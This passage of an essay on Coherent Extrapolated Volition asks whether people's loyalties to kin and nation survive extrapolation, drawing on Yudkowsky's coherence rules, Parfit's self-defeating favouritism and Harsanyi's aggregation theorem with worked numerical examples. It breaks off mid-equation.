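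Another commenter expects people to compromise and cooperate with those they disagree with, and argues that cooperation has increased through history. If so, extrapolating people first would make agreement easier. Someone else objects that CEV is an algorithm, not a continuation of historical trends. People can also compromise without becoming impartial. A Northerner who accepts 10 units each as the best deal she can get still wants 11.9 for her own people.

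People can easily expect that others will be the ones who change. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. He thinks they would want the AI to extrapolate humanity far enough for everyone to see the light of Islam, as they expect everyone would. A commenter under the post mocks the idea that people who disagree with one's ideology do so because they had deprived childhoods or haven't learned the maths, and that CEV will correct this. A nationalist and a cosmopolitan could both welcome "grown up farther together" because each expects the other to adopt their view, and at least one of them would be wrong.

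### Different starting points and different paths

Even if people came to agree, what they agreed on might depend on where they started. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different "attractors", end points that the people who reached them would endorse and that the AI would have no reason to leave. One could be a society in which everyone cares equally about everyone, and another could be a society of devoted families who respect each other's devotion. He is content with any of them so long as people end up in a nice place to live. That is reasonable if the only aim is to avoid disaster, but it means CEV could produce impartial people from one starting definition and partial people from another.

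He also worries that social influence could make people worse. Perhaps only 20% of people would become nice when extrapolated, and the other 80% might make sure that the 20% "also grew into selfish bastards". Favouritism could spread in a similar way even if nobody were selfish. If eight of the ten people in the example firmly believed in putting family first, they might persuade the other two over years together.

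A society can change people's aims as well as their beliefs about how to achieve them. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, another LessWrong post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who cares about hunting well and becoming chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about Conway's Game of Life, a simple mathematical model of growing and dying cells. Learning more about hunting would not give the hunter-gatherer the computer scientist's aim. Similarly, a child raised in a village where cousins share everything may form different loyalties than if the same child were raised in a city flat, and neither set of loyalties would rest on a factual mistake.

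The order of events can matter too. Someone who hears a moving speech about the brotherhood of man before she has children may take it as a guide for life, but if she first hears it after her son falls ill, she may think the speaker a fool. When such accidents make the outcome unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the AI to treat the result as a range of possibilities and leave people's options open.

A person may also approve of every step and still reject where the steps lead. The mother who paid for her son's operation might agree to become a little fairer to his classmates, and the slightly fairer person she became might then agree to be a little fairer to strangers. After a hundred such steps, she might give the money for his operation to someone else's child. Her present self would be appalled by a decision that her final self found obvious. Yudkowsky's original rules would have the AI trust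 these distant selves more when they warn against something than when they call for something positive. Her final self could perhaps warn her against a cruelty she had failed to notice, but would need much stronger grounds to redirect her savings. Yudkowsky took back these rules, among others, within days.

A commenter under the coherence-versus-extrapolation post proposes a stricter safeguard, under which the AI acts for a group only where the group's present and extrapolated wishes agree, because people might be unable to tell whether the AI had extrapolated them correctly. The mother's present and final selves both want her son to live, so the AI could help with that, but it could not take away his operation. The safeguard would protect her love equally from correct and incorrect extrapolations.

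### Conflicting loyalties within one person

A single person can have conflicting loyalties. Suppose one of the Northerners, Clara, has a Southern father. She may care equally about the two nations and want 10 units for everyone, just as an impartial person would. But if the Islanders also needed some of the units, she might want to give them very few. By Gert's definition, she would be impartial when dividing units between Northerners and Southerners but partial when the group includes Islanders. Growing up together could have the same effect on the other nine, who might come to think of North and South as one people and of the Islanders as outsiders.

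Other conflicts are harder to settle. A man would hide his brother if their village wanted to punish the brother for a theft. He would also hide the village's grain from the national tax collector, but he would report his brother for selling secrets to the country's enemies. He puts brother before village, village before country, and country before brother, so whichever loyalty he acts on, he ranks another above it.

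Arbital uses pizza toppings to illustrate this kind of circle. Someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions, perhaps because each comparison draws attention to a different quality. Yudkowsky suggests several ways an AI could help. It could ask the person to choose among all three at once, or work out which topping they would enjoy most. It could leave the choice to them and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. It could also explain the circle and see what they then ask for. If their answer depended heavily on how the AI explained the circle, though, it should use one of the other methods.

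Measuring enjoyment would be a poor way to settle the man's loyalties, because he isn't trying to enjoy himself. Explaining the circle to him might help if he had never compared all three cases. If he still felt all three obligations, the AI could leave the choice to him and try to prevent situations that would force him to betray someone.

The wish to be a better person may not settle such conflicts either. Fred's firm belief and growing hope were opposed only by hatred, but an official whose nephew applies for a job may hope to be both a fairer official and a kinder aunt. Yudkowsky says that uncertainty about what kind of person to become can affect "hundreds or millions of other decisions", so this clause may make a volition less predictable. Arbital adds better self-control to the ways of extrapolating a person, but acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of the self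 should control the others.

### When people share no common wish

When asked how the AI would force people's volitions to agree, Yudkowsky answers that it "doesn't force anything". The AI tries to work out what humanity wants, and it may find that humanity can't be said to want anything. If people's extrapolated wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, an early version of the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down safely. The objection that loyal people might never converge therefore shows that CEV might do nothing about the matters on which they disagree, not that it would impose a false agreement on them. On Arbital, Yudkowsky is less willing to accept a complete failure to agree, which he says would probably mean that the programmers had chosen a silly way to define volition.

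Yudkowsky would let the AI vary how far it extrapolates people, and try one alternative order for the steps, before giving up. It would have to look only for agreement, search no more than a few options and accept a good enough result rather than seek the best one. A "Last Judge", a person who could approve or reject the answer, would then check whether it made sense.

Where a search of this kind starts could determine whether partial loyalty survives. Suppose the ten people still disagree after fifty simulated years, all agree after a hundred that each nation may favour its own members with an equal share per person, and all care equally about one another after two hundred. An AI that started with short extrapolations and accepted the first agreement would stop at a hundred years, when everyone still favoured their own nation. If it started at two hundred, it would find ten impartial people.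 Yudkowsky does not say where it should start.

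## What loyal people's wishes can agree on, and what happens where they do not

People who still favor their own kin, community or nation after extrapolation may want some of the same things. CEV acts only on those shared wishes, so its outcome depends heavily on what counts as agreement, which Yudkowsky explained in some detail in 2004.

### The rules of coherence and influence

Coherence rises when more people actively want something, and when they want it more strongly or as part of a more settled philosophy. It falls when more people actively oppose the same thing, though muddled opposition counts for less. People who don't care either way make no difference.

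A determined minority can therefore outweigh a half-hearted majority. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. In a town, for instance, 60% of people might grumble about a sect's bells but miss them if they stopped, while the 10% who belong to the sect think silencing the bells would be a grave sin. The sect could well prevail. But the essay gives no formula for weighing the two sides, so we can't tell what would happen if the 60% hated the bells as firmly as the 10% loved them.

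Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it. In his scheme, the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen. It needs very wide agreement to steer people into a narrow range of possible futures, because that closes off all the others. Keeping them out of a narrow range takes much less agreement, because most futures stay open. It would therefore be far easier to justify banning one nerve gas than deciding what every family will eat on a given day.

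The same caution applies to wishes that only our distant future selves would have. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they would value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If our distant selves valued small nations in this way, the AI might keep a small nation from disappearing, but it would not found new ones.

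He soon demoted these rules from the starting procedure. He had come to think that a "sufficiently strong win" might need to be able to rewrite that procedure entirely, but he doesn't say how strong. Elsewhere in the essay he imagines the AI being 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people agree on some proposition, and thinks this might be enough to write the procedure's successor, which would matter a great deal to the roughly 20% who don't agree.

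### Do hatreds cancel while love adds up?

Yudkowsky claims that national hatreds cancel out, while the love of a Gandhi or a King adds up. He compares wishes that add up to the photons in a laser, and jokes that love therefore obeys Bose-Einstein statistics, which allow any number of photons to be in the same state, while hatred obeys Fermi-Dirac statistics, which prevent any two electrons from doing so.

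The part about Gandhi and King is right when people's love has the same object. If both men want every child to have enough to eat, they want the same thing, and a third person with the same wish strengthens the agreement. But most love does not have a shared object. When two mothers each want the last place on a hospital trial for their own child, their wishes behave like the electrons, though neither is hateful. Adding a thousand equally loving mothers would make the conflict worse.

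Hatreds don't always conflict. Suppose a hostile Northerner wants to destroy 10 of the South's units and a hostile Southerner wants to destroy 10 of the North's. An AI could do both. But Northerners and Southerners also want to keep their own units, as they would even if they hated nobody, and their objections to losing them are what stop the destruction.

Hatreds can even add up. If all ten people hated the Islanders, their hatred would have a single object, as Gandhi's and King's love did, so they would agree. If there were only two Islanders, their hatred in return would cancel little of this. A small minority that hated nobody would have no hatred to cancel it with.

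If CEV protects such a minority, it does so because blocking an action is easy. The Islanders' wish not to be harmed is very strong and not muddled. The majority's hatred may well be muddled, as Fred's hatred of Steve was, and may matter less to them than they suppose. Arbital describes a similar case, in which most people don't care about animals but a few care a great deal. Those few should be able to stop an AI from hurting animals, because hardly anyone else would gain much from the harm.

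This protection has gaps. It is strongest when the majority has little at stake, but some majorities care intensely about how the people they hate are treated. A minority's objection might also be enough to stop the AI from persecuting it, but not enough to make the AI intervene when the majority persecutes it, because the majority could object to the intervention.

The rules that make blocking easy are among those Yudkowsky demoted, so the starting procedure may not contain them. He calls it "a real possibility" that if 80% of people cohered in one unit and 20% in another, the 80% would vote to disenfranchise the 20%. One questioner was unhappy that CEV did not rule this out. Yudkowsky replied that if he wrote a bill of rights into the starting procedure, he would be taking over the world, and that he would get at least three of any ten rights wrong. He guesses that the people whom the AI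 extrapolates would put a bill of rights into whatever came next. Perhaps they would, but a minority whose neighbours hate it has reason to want a stronger assurance.

### What the ten people could agree on

We can try the original rules on the six Northerners and four Southerners, with 100 units still to divide. Suppose a person needs 3 units to stay alive and nobody is hostile.

| Proposal | For | Against | Likely result |
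|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to the North | At most six | Four, very strongly | Fails |
| 11.9 units for each Northerner, 7.1 for each Southerner | Six | Four | Fails |
| No one starves | Ten | Nobody | Passes |
| My own nation comes first | Ten, but for two different outcomes | Each nation opposes the other's | Fails |
| Everyone may favour their own | Perhaps ten | Anyone who expects to lose by it | May pass |

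Giving everything to the North fails even if all six Northerners want it, because the four people who would starve object as strongly as anyone can. With the moderate care weights from earlier, the Northerners don't want it anyway. They want 11.9 units each, but such a specific division would need far more agreement than six people against four.

Loyal people can agree that no one should starve. Each person wants this for themselves and their own people, and nobody minds if it also covers the others. It uses only 30 units, and the other 70 can still be divided in any way.

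All ten might say "my own nation comes first", but the Northerners would mean the North and the Southerners the South. Yudkowsky discusses a cruder version of this through the example of Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky says he will delete your name from any advice you give him before he looks at it, and then asks what general policy you want him to follow. With the names deleted, a Southerner could apply whatever remains of "the North first" to the South. A loyal Northerner can still ask for a permission that covers everyone.

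Such a permission also fits the world Yudkowsky hoped for, in which the AI would set a few background rules and not manage the details of people's lives. All ten people could want it out of loyalty to their own nations, since each nation gains the same freedom.

But not everyone gains equally from being allowed to favour their own. An orphan has no parents to favour her, and a citizen of a poor country has compatriots with little to give. Someone who thinks that all children matter equally may object on principle. Objections from any of these people could weaken the agreement, and under the original rules a few strong ones could block it. They would have less reason to object if people could favour their own only after everyone had enough to live on. That condition makes the permission less attractive to the richest families and more attractive to nearly everyone else.

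Arbital makes a broader case for agreeing on general methods when people disagree about results. Two scientists, Millikan and Nannikan, have very different figures for the mass of the electron. Neither wants an AI to adopt the other's figure or one in between, but both can accept an AI that weighs the evidence properly. This works because each scientist wants the true figure, whereas the mothers at the hospital are not looking for a fact. The mothers could still agree that the sickest child should get the place if asked before either child fell ill. Once a mother knows that the other child is sicker, she also knows that her own child would not get the place under this rule.

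### How loyalty can defeat itself

So far the ten people have agreed only on things that require little sacrifice from anyone. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes cases in which loyal people have reason to agree on much more, including giving up their favouritism.

Suppose Nora and Samir are strangers with one child each. Each can give either their own child a benefit of 1 or the other's child a benefit of 2, and they cannot communicate.

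| | Samir helps his own child | Samir helps Nora's child |
|---|---|---|
| Nora helps her own child | Each child gets 1 | Nora's child gets 3, Samir's gets 0 |
| Nora helps Samir's child | Nora's child gets 0, Samir's gets 3 | Each child gets 2 |

Whatever Samir does, Nora's child gets 1 more if she helps her own child, and the same is true for Samir and his child. If both parents help their own child, each child gets 1, instead of the 2 each would get if neither parent did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, except that both parents are acting for their children rather than for themselves.

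Parfit calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" when this happens. In the definition that Adams (1989) takes from him, it must be certain that if everyone successfully follows the theory, each person's aims under that theory will turn out worse than if nobody had followed it. The complaint against favouritism is therefore that it is bad for Nora's own child, and so bad by Nora's own standard, rather than that it is bad for children in general. Adams notes that Parfit thinks consequentialism and the pursuit of self-interest can also be self-defeating in a way, but that only common-sense morality fails in its own terms as a result. Someone who believes in self-interest can say that it was only ever advice for individuals, whereas Parfit thinks a moral theory has to work when everybody follows it.

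If Nora and Samir could talk, they could solve the problem by each promising to help the other's child on condition that the other promises the same. Parfit points out that, by the standards of ordinary loyalty, they should make this promise, since it is the best thing either of them can do for their own child. Under his revised morality, people should therefore stop favouring their own in such cases, but the rest of common-sense morality is unchanged.

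The promise matters more for CEV than the verdict on morality does. A parent may regard her love as a plain wish and have no theory about how everyone should act, but she would still rather her child got 2 than 1. The AI could carry out both halves of the exchange, so neither parent would have to trust the other. Each parent would prefer that only the other stop favouring their own child, but those two wishes conflict. That leaves an agreement to treat the children alike, which each parent can want without caring about the other's child.

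Larger groups face the same problem, and Parfit thinks it is much more common there. His example is a fishing community with declining stocks. To put numbers on it, suppose ten people fish the same lake and have one child each. Anyone who holds back has 3 fewer fish for their own child, but the stock recovers enough to give every child 1 more. If all ten hold back, each child gets 7 more fish than if nobody had. A parent who cheats while the other nine hold back gets 9 more for her child, so she always has a reason to cheat.

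Some people will cheat. Parfit answers that each parent ought to hold back if enough others do, where "enough" means the smallest number whose own children do better than if nobody had held back. Here that number is four. If four parents hold back, each of their children gains 1 fish, and each child of the other six gains 4. The four Southerners could save the lake by themselves and leave their own children slightly better off, though they might not like seeing the Northerners' children gain more.

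Nations have the same difficulty. Parfit notes that most governments believe they should put their own citizens first, and that there are several ways in which all their citizens can end up worse off when every government does so.

### When the argument fails to reach impartiality

Nora and Samir can both gain from an exchange because each can do more for the other's child than for their own. If instead each could give their own child 2 or the other's child 1, perhaps because parents know their own children best, both children would do better under favouritism. The 100 units, however, are a fixed stock, so every unit that goes to the South is one that the North doesn't get. A Northerner who gives up her favouritism gets nothing in return, so Parfit's argument gives her no reason to accept 10 units each.

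Unequal positions can also prevent agreement. Suppose Nora is rich and can give either 10 units of benefit to her own child or 12 to Samir's, while Samir can give either 1 to his own child or 2 to Nora's. If both favour their own, Nora's child gets 10 and Samir's gets 1. If neither does, Nora's child gets 2 and Samir's gets 12. The total rises from 11 to 14, but Nora's child loses 8. An impartial person would favour the exchange, but Nora would refuse it because she is partial to her own child.

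Parfit considers treating every situation in which people could help strangers more effectively than their own loved ones as a single enormous case, and arguing that everyone should become impartial across all of it. Most people's loved ones would then fare better. Some people's would not, and he compares these people to the rich and powerful, who have bodyguards and attendants and could happily live in a world where nobody helps strangers in distress. Telling them that things would be better on the whole assumes the impartial view that the argument was meant to establish. He therefore argues only for the narrower revision, which covers cases where everyone in the group gains. Many loyal people could accept that revision and remain as partial as ever in other cases.

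Whether loyal people's wishes can agree also depends on the kind of loyalty they have. A patriot who wants his country to prosper will welcome an exchange that doubles both countries' wealth. One who wants his country to be ahead of its rival gains nothing from it, since their relative wealth stays the same.

Parfit has a separate version of the parents' case for someone who wants to be the one who helps. Each parent can either enable themselves to give their own child some benefit or enable the other parent to give the other child a larger one. If both choose the second option, each parent can do more for their own child. An AI that respected the wish to be the one who helps would give Nora time, money or medicine to use for her child, and would not look after the child in her place.

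Love may prevent people from keeping the bargain. In Parfit's extreme case, two parents have four children each, all in mortal danger, and each parent can save either one of their own or three of the other's. Two children live if both parents save their own, and six live if both save the other's. A loving parent may be unable to leave her own child to die, and Parfit thinks it is on the whole better for parents to love their children like this, even though people will sometimes die as a result. But he thinks governments ought to be able to stop favouring their citizens when this is better for all their citizens.

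An AI would change this case a good deal, because it could save the six children itself and no parent would have to walk past their own. A parent who could never carry out the exchange might desperately want someone else to do it. Others might feel they had agreed to abandon a child. Their volitions would be muddled, and the AI would have to be careful about claiming that they agreed.

### Whom inaction favours

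Even with these agreements, people will disagree about many things. Arbital's answer is that the AI should leave those things alone. If people coherently want to avoid being eaten by a machine that turns everything into paperclips, but want different toppings on their pizza, the AI should stop the machine and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

This policy is sensible for pizza because everyone can order their own, but there are only 100 units to divide. If they are in a Northern warehouse, leaving the matter alone gives the North everything, the division that failed as a proposal. If they are in a Southern warehouse, each Southerner gets 25 and the Northerners get nothing. If they are in a field between the two, the six Northerners will probably reach them first. "No one starves" would improve all of these outcomes, but it guarantees each person only 3 units.

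Inaction therefore benefits whoever already has the goods or is best placed to take them. Letting everyone favour their own has the same effect, because people can only do so with what they have. A commenter under the Arbital entry imagines becoming dictator of the world and trying not to be a jerk about it. He could divide all resources equally among living people or do nothing, and he thinks people would justifiably object to either.

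The power to block makes this worse. It helps a hated minority because they object strongly and clearly to being harmed, but a rich minority can object just as strongly to losing its land. The original rules consider how firmly people hold a wish, but not whether they acquired their property honestly. Extrapolation might make the landowners more willing to give up their land, or it might help them think of better arguments for keeping it.

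Agreements on other matters can entrench the existing distribution too. All ten people might want the AI to prevent war. If it did so while the North held the warehouse, the Southerners would have no way to get more except by asking. Southerners who foresaw this might refuse to support a ban on war until they were promised a share.

There is still a case for leaving disputes alone. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to give humanity emergency first aid, not to do its work for it, and two nations whose people are safe and well fed may reach a settlement that an AI would not have predicted. An AI that imposed a settlement would be acting on a wish that people don't share. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, goes further in this direction. It names CEV as a precursor but does not assume that flourishing has a coherent endpoint, and it aims for a messier collection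 of actors with many different goals. This avoids having to find one answer for everybody, but it doesn't settle who gets something that both sides claim, such as a warehouse.

Arbital also has an example in which the helper acts. Two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind. You should look for a kind that both like. If there isn't one, you find a kind that one likes and the other doesn't much mind, and decide who wins by a coin toss or something similar. A coin toss would suit the mothers at the hospital, since each would rather have half a chance of the place than see it go unused. It might also suit the ten people, if the units would otherwise rot, but they would have to agree on how to weight the coin. The North would have a 60% chance of winning if every person had an equal chance of deciding, and a 50% chance if every nation did.

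## When favouritism cancels in a sum of utilities

A coin toss would give all 100 units to one nation. An AI could instead score every possible division for each person, add up the scores and choose the division with the highest total. Yudkowsky did not propose this. Under his original rules, strong opposition can stop the AI from acting, whereas in a sum it only lowers the total. But adding is an obvious way to combine conflicting wishes, and a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 makes it hard to avoid. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post, applies the theorem to an AI that must combine everyone's preferences, and concludes that people who dislike adding had "better learn to like it".

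### Harsanyi's theorem

The scores come from people's choices between gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) imagine someone who likes bananas most and coconuts least in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The banana's utility is set at 1 and the coconut's at 0. If she would be equally happy with a strawberry or with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, the strawberry has a utility of 0.7.

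Harsanyi wrote about a moral observer, but we can put an AI in the observer's place. The theorem then has three assumptions:

- Everyone's preferences are consistent enough for such numbers to describe them. A person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
- The AI's own ranking of gambles is consistent in the same way.
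- If two gambles are equally good for everyone, the AI ranks them equally. If one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, the AI ranks it higher. This is the Pareto condition.

It follows that the AI must rank gambles by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

To see why, suppose Ann wants an apple and Bob wants a strawberry, and anyone who doesn't get their fruit gets a coconut. The AI can toss a silver coin, which gives both of them their fruit on heads and neither on tails, or a gold coin, which gives only Ann hers on heads and only Bob his on tails. Either coin gives each of them a 50% chance of getting their fruit, so they don't mind which one the AI uses, and the AI must rank the coins equally. The values of "both" and "neither" must therefore add up to the same total as the values of "only Ann" and "only Bob". If "neither" is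 worth 0 to the AI, "both" is worth the sum of "only Ann" and "only Bob".

People who care about equality may not like this result, because the silver coin always leaves Ann and Bob equal, while the gold coin always leaves one of them disappointed. An AI that valued equality for its own sake might choose the silver coin even if it landed heads only 49% of the time, although Ann and Bob would both prefer the gold coin's 50% chance. The LessWrong post treats overriding a shared preference like this as a decisive reason not to add a term for equality. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who accept the Pareto condition for certain outcomes and reject it for gambles. These philosophers could say that Ann and Bob's agreement before the toss matters less than how they end up.

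The theorem also gives the AI no reason to toss a coin between the two mothers at the hospital. If it weights their utilities equally and the children would benefit equally, it is indifferent between tossing a coin and picking a child. A commenter under the LessWrong post thinks this is a problem when people will cooperate only if they get a fair chance. In his example, one agent wants most of the universe turned into paperclips, the other wants staples, and each would have a 30% chance of winning a fight. A fair coin toss would raise each agent's chance to 50%, but guaranteeing victory to either would leave the other worse off than fighting. An AI that obeys the theorem cannot rank the toss above both guaranteed victories. Another commenter mentions Yudkowsky's suggestion that a coin toss could determine the AI's utility function, but the agents would still have to agree on the odds.

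The assumption of consistency excludes some loyal people, such as the man whose loyalties to brother, village and country form a circle, because he has no utility function. People who merely can't compare two obligations are easier to include. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) extended the theorem to them in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, but their version gives a set of aggregation rules instead of a single one. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that an AI should aim at aggregate preferences at all, but anyone who doesn't share that doubt must still choose the weights.

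### Choosing the weights

An AI that gave each Northerner's utility a thousand times the weight of a Southerner's would satisfy all three assumptions. To rule this out, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a Principle of Impartiality: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of wellbeing, they are equally good. Loyal people might reject this principle as a description of what they want but accept it as a rule for an AI that serves both nations. The principle makes sense only if we can compare different people's wellbeing. Harsanyi thought that moral agents have to act as if they could make such comparisons, even if they lack the facts to make them objectively.

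Each person's weight also has to stay the same across questions. In another commenter's example, Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. Both would choose the breast cancer cure. But suppose the AI doubles Alice's weight on breast cancer and Bob's on prostate cancer, because each disease mainly affects that person's sex. The prostate cure now scores 210 and the breast cancer cure 180, so the AI chooses the prostate cure, even though both people prefer the other. It could make the same mistake if it gave Northerners extra weight on Northern questions and Southerners extra weight on Southern ones.

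### Adding up care weights

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state the theorem in terms of what is good for each person. CEV starts from what people want, which includes what they want for others, so we can use the care weights from earlier. If x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten people's levels of wellbeing and aᵢⱼ is person i's care weight for person j, then person i's utility is:

uᵢ = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢ₁₀x₁₀

Suppose each person has a care weight of 1 for every compatriot, including herself, and 0.25 for every foreigner. This favouritism is stronger than the rough figure of 0.6 from the survey, which makes its effects easier to see. If the AI adds up all ten utilities with equal weight, the care weights add up as follows:

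| Care weights from | For each Northerner | For each Southerner |
|---|---|---|
| Six Northerners | 6 × 1 = 6 | 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 |
| Four Southerners | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Total | 7 | 5.5 |

A Northerner's wellbeing therefore has a total weight of 7 and a Southerner's 5.5, although the AI gave all ten people's utilities equal weight. If we write the care weights as a matrix, with a row for each person who cares and a column for each person they care about, the total weight on a person's wellbeing is the sum of her column.

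Favouritism cancels exactly when all the column sums are equal. With five people in each nation, everyone's total would be 6.25, and the sum of utilities would be a constant multiple of what it would be if nobody had favoured anyone. The love doesn't have to be mutual. If Ann loves Bob, Bob loves Carla and Carla loves Ann, all with the same care weight, their totals are equal because each is loved by one person.

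Selfishness also cancels, because each person gets extra weight from exactly one person, herself. If each of the ten people cared ten times as much about herself as about a compatriot, every column sum would rise by 9, to 16 for a Northerner and 14.5 for a Southerner. The difference would still be 1.5, but it would be a much smaller share of the total.

Family loyalty would nearly cancel if families were similar in size and equally close, though an orphan would still count less than a child with two devoted parents. National loyalty is less likely to cancel because nations differ greatly in size. With these care weights and a world population of 8 billion, someone from a nation of 1.4 billion would count about one and a half times as much as someone from a nation of 400,000.

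An AI could remove the imbalance by weighting people's utilities differently. In the example, it would have to give each Southerner's utility 1.5 times the weight of a Northerner's, which would make both column sums 7.5. The four Southerners would then have the same total weight as the six Northerners. So to treat all ten people's wellbeing equally, the AI would have to give some of them more say than others, and the Northerners might well object.

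### Putting utilities on a common scale

Care weights depend partly on the choice of scale. If one Northerner multiplied all her care weights by ten, she would choose between gambles exactly as before, but in a simple sum each Northerner would now count for 16 and each Southerner for 7.75. The LessWrong post therefore says that an AI should normalise everyone's utility before adding, but it doesn't explain how to normalise.

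One method is to divide each person's care weights by their total, so that they sum to 1. A Northerner's weights add up to 7 and a Southerner's to 5.5. After scaling, the column sums are:

- for a Northerner, 6 × (1 ÷ 7) + 4 × (0.25 ÷ 5.5), or about 1.04;
- for a Southerner, 4 × (1 ÷ 5.5) + 6 × (0.25 ÷ 7), or about 0.94.

Most of the imbalance has gone. The rest would disappear if people cared nothing for foreigners. Each of the six Northerners would then give every Northerner a weight of 1/6, and each of the four Southerners would give every Southerner a weight of 1/4, so everyone would have a total weight of 1. Without scaling, each Northerner would have a total weight of 6 and each Southerner a total weight of 4.

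With scaling, the smaller nation is worse off when people care a little about foreigners than when they don't care about them. Each person has one unit of care to distribute, and a Southerner has more foreigners to share it with. She gives about 27% of it to the North, while a Northerner gives only about 14% to the South. The balance returns if everyone cares equally about everybody.

Another method is to give each person's best outcome a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0, as with the banana and the coconut. Suppose every unit adds the same amount of wellbeing. A Northerner's utility is then 100 if the North gets everything and 25 if the South does, and a Southerner's is the reverse. The gap between best and worst is 75 for all ten people, so this scaling leaves the ratio at 7 to 5.5. Both methods treat everyone by the same rule, and Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to prefer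 either.

Scaling also doesn't stop a nation from gaining by becoming more loyal. If the Southerners doubled their care weights for one another, their scaled weights would shift towards the South, and each Southerner would count for about 1.06 and each Northerner for about 0.96. With or without scaling, Southern parents would therefore have a reason to raise children who are more loyal to the South. The LessWrong post assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences partly because people would otherwise have an incentive to modify one another to suit themselves.

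### Hatred in the sum

Yudkowsky thinks that hatreds cancel out. To test this, suppose that everyone still has a care weight of 1 for compatriots but now has −1 for foreigners. Six people want a Northerner to do well and four want her to do badly, so her total weight in the unscaled sum is +2. Four people want a Southerner to do well and six want her to do badly, so her total weight is −2. The AI could therefore raise the sum by destroying the South's units, even if the North gained nothing.

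With five people in each nation, each nation's hatred would cancel the other nation's love for its own people, so everyone would count for 0. The AI would then be indifferent between feeding all ten people and starving them.

A small minority is in much more danger. If the ten people mildly dislike the two Islanders, with a care weight of −0.25, and each Islander gives herself and the other a weight of 1, each Islander's total weight is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, even if the Islanders hate no one. If each Islander cared ten times as much about herself, her total would be +8.5, which would protect her from these ten people but not from a hundred who disliked her just as mildly. Yudkowsky's original rules would probably protect the Islanders better, because in a sum enough mild preferences can outweigh any objection.

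Dividing by the total of a person's care weights doesn't help with hostility. A Southerner's weights now add up to −2, so dividing by that total would reverse her preferences. If the AI ignored the minus signs when computing the total, everyone's weights would shrink by the same factor and the Southerners would still count negatively.

### Linear and logarithmic wellbeing

The column sums give the weight of each person's wellbeing, but how many units each person gets also depends on how units affect wellbeing. If wellbeing is linear, so that every unit adds the same amount, a unit raises the sum of utilities by 7 if it goes to a Northerner and by 5.5 if it goes to a Southerner. The AI therefore sends all 100 units to the North. It would do the same if the weights were 1.04 and 0.94, because the size of the difference doesn't matter.

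If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of the units received, the best division gives each person units in proportion to their column sum. Each Northerner gets 100 × 7 ÷ (6 × 7 + 4 × 5.5), or about 10.9 units, and each Southerner gets about 8.6. This is much closer to equality than the division either side would choose. With these care weights, a Northerner would give each Northerner about 14.3 units and each Southerner 3.6, while a Southerner would give each Southerner about 18.2 and each Northerner 4.5.

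| Care weight for foreigners | Scaling | Northerner and Southerner count | Linear wellbeing | Units each with logarithmic wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | 7 and 5.5 | All to the North | 10.9 and 8.6 |
| 0.25 | Weights sum to 1 | 1.04 and 0.94 | All to the North | 10.4 and 9.4 |
| 0 | None | 6 and 4 | All to the North | 11.5 and 7.7 |
| 0 | Weights sum to 1 | 1 and 1 | Every division that uses all the units is equally good | 10 and 10 |
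| −1 | None | +2 and −2 | All to the North | As little as possible for the South |

Even when favouritism cancels completely, the AI doesn't favour equal shares if wellbeing rises linearly with resources. It has no preference between giving ten people 10 units each and giving one of them all 100.

In a related objection, the economist Amartya Sen and others rejected Harsanyi's use of the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing (Mongin 1994, *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*). The theorem is about utilities that describe people's choices between gambles, and these need not rise in proportion to wellbeing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a utility equal to the square root of wellbeing. Two people with 5 units of wellbeing each then have a higher total utility than one with 10 and one with 0, although total wellbeing is the same.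 They think Sen is right that the theorem alone doesn't establish utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend Harsanyi by starting from a ranking that scores riskless options by the sum of people's utilities. They show that an observer who meets the theorem's conditions must then use a weighted version of that sum, though the weights can still be unequal.

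Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also point out that the theorem connects attitudes to inequality with attitudes to risk. Someone whose utility is linear in units would be indifferent between 10 units for certain and a coin toss for 20 or nothing. Few people would take that gamble with their food, so the logarithmic division is more realistic when people have nothing else to live on.

Diminishing returns do less to even out the split as people get richer. Suppose wellbeing depends on the logarithm of a person's total units, and all ten people already have 100 of their own. Each extra unit then lowers the value of the next one so little that the AI again sends all 100 new units to the North. The Southerners lose less wellbeing by getting nothing than they would if they were poor. But if an AI used this sum to divide the resources of a very rich civilisation, a slight imbalance in column sums could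 decide who got nearly all of them.

### Caring about other people's utility

So far, each person has cared about other people's wellbeing but not about whether their loyalties are satisfied. A woman who loves her sister may want her nephew to recover partly because her sister would be heartbroken if he didn't. To include this, we can let each person's utility depend on other people's utility:

u = x + Au

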